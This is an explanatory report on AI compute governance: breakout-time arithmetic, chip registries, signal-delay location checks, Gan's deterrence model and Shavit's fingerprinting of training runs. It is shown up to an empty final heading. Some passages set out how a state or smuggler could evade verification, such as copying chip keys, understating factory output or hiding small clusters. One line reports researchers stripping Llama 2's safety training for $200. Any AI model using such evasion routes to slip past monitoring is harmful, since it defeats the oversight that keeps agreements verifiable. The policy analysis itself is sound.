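# Using AI chip controls and chip tracking to lengthen breakout time under an international agreement

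## What breakout time means for AI and how to estimate it

Breakout time is the time a country needs, from the moment it starts breaking an agreement, to reach the capability the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control and became widely known through the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Because the negotiators could not make an Iranian bomb impossible, they aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapon-grade uranium for one, so that other governments would have time to notice and react. Before the deal, American officials had estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. To lengthen it, the deal capped the number of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) that Iran could run and the stock of partly enriched uranium it could start from.

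Proposed international limits on advanced AI face a similar problem. Many of the proposals cap compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the chips that supply it. A government could sign such an agreement, keep some chips back and train a forbidden system in secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the nuclear term "breakout time" to this case. Its open questions include how long a state would need to make AI chips in secret, and how long to build a covert data centre, given the chips and factories it already has.

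### The condition an agreement must meet

An agreement is stable only if the other parties can discover a violation and respond to it before the violator reaches the forbidden capability:

detection time + time to respond < breakout time

Barnett and Scher state this condition for a world in which rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, but it applies to any form of response. The response window, the period in which discovering a violation is still useful, is the breakout time minus the time needed to respond. If breakout takes 12 months, and governments need 4 months to agree on sanctions or restart their own programmes, they must discover the violation within 8 months. An inspection system that took 10 months would be too slow, even if it caught every violation.

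Governments can influence each of these quantities. Better monitoring shortens detection time. To lengthen breakout time, Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty scrapped warships. The time to respond depends partly on how the controls work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements based on verification with agreements based on rules built into the chips. Under built-in rules, a country that has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions may gain a longer lead, because its rivals must first disable the same restrictions on their own chips. Verification therefore looks more stable, provided it addresses the danger that led to the agreement.

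### Why the proposals centre on chips

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. The standard case for controlling compute rather than the other three comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few companies supply it.

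Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick for AI hardware, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked model at almost no cost. Inspectors can count chips and compare their speed and memory, but they can't measure talent this way. Supply is concentrated too. Sastry and colleagues found that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Controls on these chips would not affect most computing: they estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

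The same paper compares chips to centrifuges and training runs to uranium enrichment. It calls the comparison imperfect because a capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium. A more important difference for breakout time is that an AI model can help researchers build its successor, while enriched uranium does not make a country's centrifuges spin faster.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their case. Most data centres hold ordinary servers, so a satellite image of a large building is weak evidence that it is used for AI, and a determined state could put one underground. Better methods of splitting a training run across several sites would make a large, visible cluster unnecessary. Some worrying systems also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Changing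 a finished model can take even less compute. One group of researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. Countries that lose access to chips also have a strong incentive to smuggle them and, in time, to build their own supply chain.

Algorithmic progress poses a problem for a treaty that forbids a fixed level of AI capability. Each year, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level, while the most advanced systems continue to need more. Compute controls therefore remain effective against developers trying to reach the frontier but gradually become less effective against those trying to reach a fixed level. Breakout time under such a treaty will shrink unless the parties lower the permitted amount of compute as methods improve.

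### The basic sum

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The duration of a run follows from simple division:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 40% is a plausible utilisation for a well-run cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Repeating that run on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take 5×10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25×10^7 seconds, or 145 days. It would take about 4 years with 10,000 chips and about 40 years with 1,000. Sastry and colleagues assume 30% utilisation in a cost estimate, which would lengthen the 145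 days to 193.

The size of the run is the least certain number here because companies often don't disclose it. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) urges them to publish it for every model. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so runs larger than Grok 4's may well have happened unannounced. There is also evidence that a defector could manage with a smaller run. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training stages, and often considerably less. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier, and that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

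The table repeats the calculation for runs of 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP. The last column illustrates what happens if a defector can skip nine tenths of even the smaller run; it is not an estimate.

| H100s available | 5×10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

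A defector could move to the right in this table in several ways. The most obvious is to start from existing weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies have for a time obtained comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost by improving models that had already been through the expensive first stage of training. Existing weights are equivalent to Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium, because much of the work is already done when the violation begins. Better algorithms reduce the remaining work further. AI systems can then speed up the search for such algorithms, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once they can do AI research unaided, software progress alone could plausibly accelerate advances on a fixed stock of hardware.

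Other factors can make breakout take longer than calculated. The calculation covers one successful run, leaving out failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and assumes that the chips are already installed and connected. A defector without a suitable site has to build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives about 4 months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date and 12 months as the fastest plan for one that draws a gigawatt. A country that diverts a working data centre avoids these delays, and the calculation then overstates its breakout time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

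### A model in which breakout time shrinks

The calculation also treats the number of chips as fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, drops that assumption and offers the fullest model of the problem so far. It considers two countries that agree to pause, a leader and a follower six months behind, and defines breakout time as the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader by advancing in secret.

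The follower moves forward partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, that is, by picking up what the leader has already worked out. With constant speeds, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, so the last stretch is slow, and a six-month lead takes 12 months to make up. That 12 months is an input. Gan takes it, along with the six-month lag, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the full model to both. The fit implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the outset.

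The model also accounts for the effect of waiting. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later can use more hardware. After two years of full compliance, the follower would need only 5.74 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed to deter (findings per month) | Can the agreement hold? |
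|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The last two columns come from a game between the two governments. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and nobody responds in time. A country caught within the response window gets the racing payoff. Compliance is the better choice if the chance of escaping detection is at most (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 68%. This requires monitoring that produces at least 0.383 findings per month divided by the window in months, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. The parties will not pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 each gains from cooperating, which at the assumed price limits it to 0.0556 findings per month. The required rate reaches that limit when the window is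 6.89 months. With a shorter window, which the main example reaches at month 18.9, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth to its members.

How long the agreement can hold depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. In a planned 36-month pause, it can hold through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but cannot hold even on the first day if monitoring costs twice as much. If a government needs two months to react by restarting its own programme, the agreement can hold only through month 10.9, rather than month 18.9.

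Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values the two countries place on survival and strategic control. When Gan replaces the game's mild risk figures with those of the underlying scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The results also depend heavily on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive in itself, but in the same calibration a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final milestone first. The dates therefore deserve little confidence. The mechanism is more reliable. As long as chips accumulate, the same lead in capability provides less and less time.

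Deterrence in this model only makes cheating unprofitable on average, and a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10% would require about 0.19 findings per month at the start of the pause, more than three times what the parties are willing to pay for. Parties who fear a catastrophe from a single successful breakout would need much cheaper monitoring, or would have to value the agreement far more than Gan's countries do.

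The model measures time by compute growth, so an agreement that stopped the parties from adding chips would also stop its clock. Without such a term, the growth rate it assumes is fairly close to the real one. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the worldwide total, and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds slower growth in the capacity sold each quarter. The division of chips between the rivals matters too. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement on the baseline terms could never begin. Compute is currently divided unevenly, with 72% of the global total since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

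In Gan's calibration, however, hardware limits lengthen the follower's catch-up time less than secrecy does. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving diffusion through secrecy lengthens it to 14.9. This ranking follows largely from the assumption that the follower copies most of what it knows, and Gan does not compare what the measures would cost. Still, the result suggests that an agreement should not rely on chip controls alone.

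### How much time is enough

There is no agreed target for AI breakout time. One proposal for an AI pause, published in September 2026, calls for at least two to three years, measured to the point where AI could improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. The proposal starts from the one-year breakout time that the Iran nuclear deal secured, which is roughly how long governments and international bodies need to act. It adds a margin because AI progress can speed up further progress and is harder to predict than enrichment, so the estimate may be badly wrong. If breakout took only a third of the estimated time, a three-year target would still leave a year to act, but a one-year target would leave four months, which might not be enough.

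Barnett and Scher doubt that limits on compute can guarantee a long breakout time. They warn that if a country already has AI systems that can automate AI research, its breakout time may be very short even with limited compute. Such systems reduce the FLOP a defector needs, which is the numerator in the basic calculation, and inspectors can't tell by how much from counting chips. Barnett and Scher conclude that countries might have to delete their most capable models and go back to weaker ones, and they add that verifying the deletion looks difficult. A country could easily keep a copy, since a model is a file.

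The two positions overlap. The September proposal also accepts that the parties may have to destroy the weights of today's strongest models. It treats chips and models as partial substitutes, so an agreement that permits a stronger model must permit fewer chips to keep the same breakout time. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can estimate how many fewer. Until someone measures how much the best current models speed up research on a small cluster, negotiators can use a target in years only as a goal, not as a forecast.

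A country may also leave an agreement openly, after the notice its withdrawal clause requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state gives up its large chip clusters under supervision. This protects the remaining members against the one that leaves. Finke recommends 4 months, so that signatories can leave quickly if a non-signatory acquires enough chips to match them and starts building a data centre. Four months is the shortest time in which such a data centre has been built.

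Once the parties choose a target breakout time, they can reverse the basic calculation to find how many chips a defector may hold. To keep a run of 5×10^26 FLOP at least two years away, a country's hidden stock (the AI chips that the other parties cannot account for) must stay below about 20,000 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Amazon's cloud division had announced a single cluster of that size by early 2024. If a defector needs only 10^26 FLOP, the limit falls to about 4,000, and if it needs only 10^25, to about 400.

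## Counting the chips and checking where they are

A limit on hidden chips, whether 20,000 or 400, is of little use unless the other parties can tell when a country exceeds it. To do that, they have to track new chips from the factory and find the ones already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and judged that tracking new chips is feasible today, but that finding hidden ones becomes intractable as the clusters that matter get smaller.

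### From the factory to the owner

New chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. TSMC dominates both the production of the processors and the packaging step that joins each processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore compare the processors made, memory bought and finished chips shipped, and investigate any mismatch.

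A chip's chain of custody is the record of its path from the factory to a declared site. It begins when the factory finishes the chip and gives it an identity, and continues through testing, packaging, assembly into a server, sale and installation. Each step adds an entry to a chip registry, which lists every covered chip with its owner and permitted location. Chips sold before the agreement enter the registry when their owners declare them. Seven of the eight proposals include such a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten also propose that the parties refuse transfers outside the system by default and halt production at any factory they cannot track.

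The record of a chip's location is most likely to break after the chip leaves the factory. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a co-author of the report *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), describes a typical sale abroad. The chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each transaction is a chance to divert it. *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands.

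Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if every chip was where it should have been, nobody outside the company could show it for months. The roughly 50,000 chips that the audit did not find are two and a half times the 20,000 that a two-year breakout target might allow.

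### Chips that a country makes for itself

When a country imports its chips, others can check its declarations against the seller's records, but a country that makes its own chips, most importantly China, controls both sets of records. The other parties would need to inspect Chinese factories or infer their output from imported inputs such as lithography machines. Only three of the eight proposals include factory inspections, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

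They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for now because such plants are too large and complex. Understating a known factory's output looks like the more practical way to cheat, and a small understatement may be enough. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that by the end of 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Omitting 2% of that from a declaration would hide 24,000 H100-equivalents.

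Chinese production is still a modest part of the world total. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Chinese production will matter more if export controls shut out foreign chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that, under strict enforcement, American compute in 2030 would be 17 times what Chinese firms can use if Chinese chip production expands slowly, but only 5 times if it expands quickly.

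Factory counts inside China would also miss some chips that Chinese companies design but have made elsewhere. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. An accurate registry would therefore need production records from both TSMC and the Chinese factories, and a way to identify the real customer behind each order.

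### Checking location by signal delay

A registry lists where a chip should be, and location verification is any method of checking that it is there. The CSET researchers compared physical inspections, chips mailed in for examination, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and a method based on signal delay currently qualify. Satellite positioning fails because its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

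The delay method works like this:

1. A "landmark" server, at a place the verifier knows, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which establishes that this particular chip replied.
4. The server measures the time from sending to receiving and converts it into a maximum distance.

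maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign the reply. A cautious verifier would allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second, and set the limit at 1,500 km.

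A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics permits, so added delay can only make the chip look farther away. Suppose a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur has been smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A query from a server in Kuala Lumpur and the chip's reply will together take at least 25 milliseconds over fibre, whatever software the smuggler runs. Heavy delay is also suspicious in itself because, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains, it produces an implausibly wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe.

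Using several landmarks locates a chip more precisely, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, according to research that AI Frontiers cites. The best achievable accuracy is still only about 20 miles, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not a data centre from a nearby warehouse.

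The method works only if the chip's key stays secret, because another machine with a copy could answer in the chip's place. Nvidia stores the key on the chip itself, and extracting it takes highly specialised tools, but a government might well have them. The problem is worse for a chip made by one of the parties to the agreement. Its manufacturer installs the key and could keep a copy, so the other parties would want to supervise that step. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics rather than by a key, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests.

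To reply, a chip must also be switched on and connected. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in storage. A verifier therefore needs a rule for when a registered chip stops replying, such as sending an inspector after 30 days. If the inspection took another 30 days, detection would take about two months. With yearly audits alone, a chip removed the day after an inspection could be missing for a year before anyone noticed, which is too long if governments must discover a violation within eight months.

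### What the checks cost

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The chips already have the necessary communications hardware, so Nvidia would mainly have to issue new firmware, and the operator could rent landmark servers from cloud companies. IAPS adds that the scheme would work better alongside a central chip registry.

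CSET is less optimistic about delay checks. It calls their cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that they have significant shortcomings, which it thinks earlier discussion has neglected. It still prefers them to relying on inspectors. In its simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did.

The IAPS estimate covers software and servers, whereas CSET is pricing the centralised system it recommends, in which a certified third party runs the servers and inspectors follow up the leads. A delay check produces a lead, but someone still has to visit the site, establish what happened and act on it. In the US, that would fall to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is badly underfunded, according to AI Frontiers. Paying for the system itself looks like the smaller obstacle, since even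 a hundred times the IAPS estimate would be about 2% of the $4.6 billion that Megaspeed's chips were worth.

### The Chip Security Act as a test case

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, is the most developed attempt to write location checks into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate on May 9, 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House on May 15. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location verification mechanism on export-controlled AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips.

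The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. It gives the department a year and calls for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Delay checks are one way to comply, but the department could also accept on-site audits or statements from the companies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the deadline is too long and that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. CSET also favours letting companies choose their method at first, but only from methods that meet its four criteria, which a company's own statement would not meet.

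The Chip Security Act does not require a remote off switch or a location lock. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group describes this as a prohibition, but under the quoted wording such features are only not required.

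In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

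Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster on the technical point. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and combines server data with signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that it will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for government audits. Nvidia has given no start date. The company would also be checking its own customers, a conflict of interest that CSET's third-party operator would avoid.

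In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the bill would become law. It was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the act. If the March text became law in December 2026, its requirement could take effect as late as December 2027.

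Even then, an international agreement could use only part of the Act. It covers chips that are exported or change hands abroad, so it exempts those that stay in the United States, which holds most of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept checks that applied to its data centres but not to American ones. It would also want a say in who runs the landmark servers.

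### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to measure how many chips remain outside any such system. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are in China under unidentified owners, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect on the order of a million chips to remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The large data centres that Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the total.

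Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's cooperation. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below that size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size with the time a site of that size would need for a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

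| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

The middle row is the troubling one because a site that satellites would probably miss could finish such a run in under a year. Electricity records help little, since a mid-sized business ordinarily draws 0.1 MW. The 10 MW limit also holds only if nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They caution that the limit rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better, particularly with help from whistleblowers.

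Smuggling estimates give some idea of how many chips can get past existing controls. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined allegations that chips had left legitimate supply chains with reports on sellers offering them in China. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch AI's assumptions range from 10% to 80%.

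Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind that estimate.

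Epoch AI's central estimate is 33 times the 20,000-chip ceiling on hidden stock. These chips are hidden from American regulators but not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could declare them if China joined an agreement. It might have to find them first, because selling such chips is legal in China and much of the trade seems to run through dozens of small vendors. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore be wrong by more than the ceiling, and the other parties would struggle to tell whether the error was deliberate.

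MIRI's draft treaty tries to close the gap with a very low threshold, requiring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered and monitored. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the largest training run the draft permits, so one cluster of that size is not much of a threat. The low threshold is meant to stop a country from assembling a large stock of chips out of small exempt clusters. But satellites can reliably detect a cluster only if it is about 600 times larger than 16 H100s. To find clusters near the threshold, the parties would depend on sales records, informants and owners' declarations.

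A complete registry with prompt location checks would expose chips that leave their declared sites, but not what a government does with the chips it holds openly. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal until the Commerce Department restricted the practice in November 2026. Those chips would have passed every location check while Chinese developers used them from abroad. Chips in a declared government data centre would also pass, even during a forbidden training run.

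## Checking what the counted chips were used for

A forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside, because both need the same hardware and differ in their code, data and total FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check these things without seeing the owner's secrets. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.) Later verification proposals are based heavily on this design.

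### From a chip's memory to a training record

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips, and during training each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model. In Shavit's design, the firmware interrupts each chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies that piece to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of the piece, a short code that in practice only that exact data could produce. Nobody can recover the data from the hash. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or sends it to a server the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could load harmless weights just beforehand.

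An owner might also install firmware that records nothing. To prevent this, the chip must reject any firmware that its maker has not signed, and the maker must sign only versions that take fingerprints. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Attestation, in which the chip signs a record of its own software, would show that the owner installed the right version well before the inspectors arrived.

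Inspectors cannot interpret a fingerprint on its own, so the owner keeps a training transcript of every run. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training. The owner gives the inspectors only hashes of these records, and so must commit to one account before learning which parts they will examine.

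The inspectors then pick chips at random from the registry. They check each chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering, either on site or at a neutral location where the owner sends the chips. The owner must supply a matching transcript for every fingerprint, even those from small runs, because inspectors cannot tell the size of a run from its fingerprint.

Finally, the parties test whether the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they rerun short segments. They load one checkpoint, train on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware introduces small random errors, so the test allows a small difference.

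The rerun takes place on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connections. The owner loads the raw records, the cluster confirms that they match the hashes, and the inspectors learn only whether the transcript passed. The cluster can then check whatever the agreement restricts, such as total FLOP, types of training data or the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

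### How many chips to inspect

To expose a run, inspectors need to find only one chip with an incriminating fingerprint. Shavit gives the number they must sample as

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

where:

- s is the number of chips sampled in each monitoring period
- p is the desired probability of catching the run
- H is the size of the run in FLOP
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day
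- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the total number of chips
- f is the average number of fingerprints a chip records per day
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days

The term H ÷ (aTC) is the share of all chips that the run occupies. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a chip records at least one fingerprint in a monitoring period. Their product is the chance that one randomly chosen chip exposes the run.

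A training run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP, about a quarter the size of Grok 4's, would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year. If the run were hidden among 10 million H100s, it would use about one chip in 2,500. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used for the run would record at least one in a 30-day period. Each sampled chip would have a 0.038% chance of exposing the run, so inspectors would need about 6,000 samples a year, or 500 a month, for a 90% chance of catching it. With 20 million chips, roughly the number of frontier AI chips in the world today, they would need about 12,000 samples a year.

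The table extends the calculation to other runs. Its last column uses Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Samples a year, 10 million H100s | Samples a year, 20 million H100s | Inspectors for 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3×10^28 | 58 | 116 | 1 |
| 1.27×10^26 | 6,020 | 12,000 | 12 |
| 9.9×10^24 | 77,200 | 154,000 | 154 |
| 5.76×10^23 | 1.33 million | 2.66 million | 2,660 |

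Shavit estimates that checking 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number needed rises with the chips' total capacity, so a fixed limit becomes harder to police as countries add chips. If capacity kept doubling every seven months, the job would take about 2,500 inspectors within two years.

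Shavit finds that a violator who uses fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, since each extra month brings another round of sampling. The formula also makes the conservative assumption that the violator uses every chip at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, so 2,400 samples would be enough instead of 6,000.

In another respect, the formula overstates the chance of detection. Fingerprints taken before a run passes the legal limit don't prove a violation, so the 90% figure strictly applies only to runs that continue to twice the limit. To catch a run at the limit itself, inspectors must halve H, which doubles the number of samples.

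### Catching a run before it ends

Shavit's design aims to expose a run within 30 days of its end. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes such a system as providing "information, not a warning". By the time the run is exposed, the violator has already broken out and can copy the finished model in secret.

Shavit suggests setting the threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling continuously to get an earlier alarm. Suppose a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP takes 12 months and governments must again discover it by the end of month 8 to respond in time. If the last round of sampling takes a month, the evidence must exist by month 7, when the run is seven-twelfths complete. The threshold has to be half of that, or 29% of the forbidden size. For 10 million H100s, this raises the number of samples from 6,000 to about 20,600 a year, which would take 21 inspectors.

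The extra inspectors cost little, but a run that has passed only the lower threshold may still be legal, so the agreement needs a second rule. In the example Daley analyses, owners must declare large runs in advance, so an undeclared run is a breach as soon as it crosses the threshold.

An owner who expects to fail an inspection can refuse it. Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agreement could define refusal as itself a violation. Either way, the other parties get a warning on the day of the refusal, before anyone has analysed a fingerprint.

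### What the design leaves unsolved

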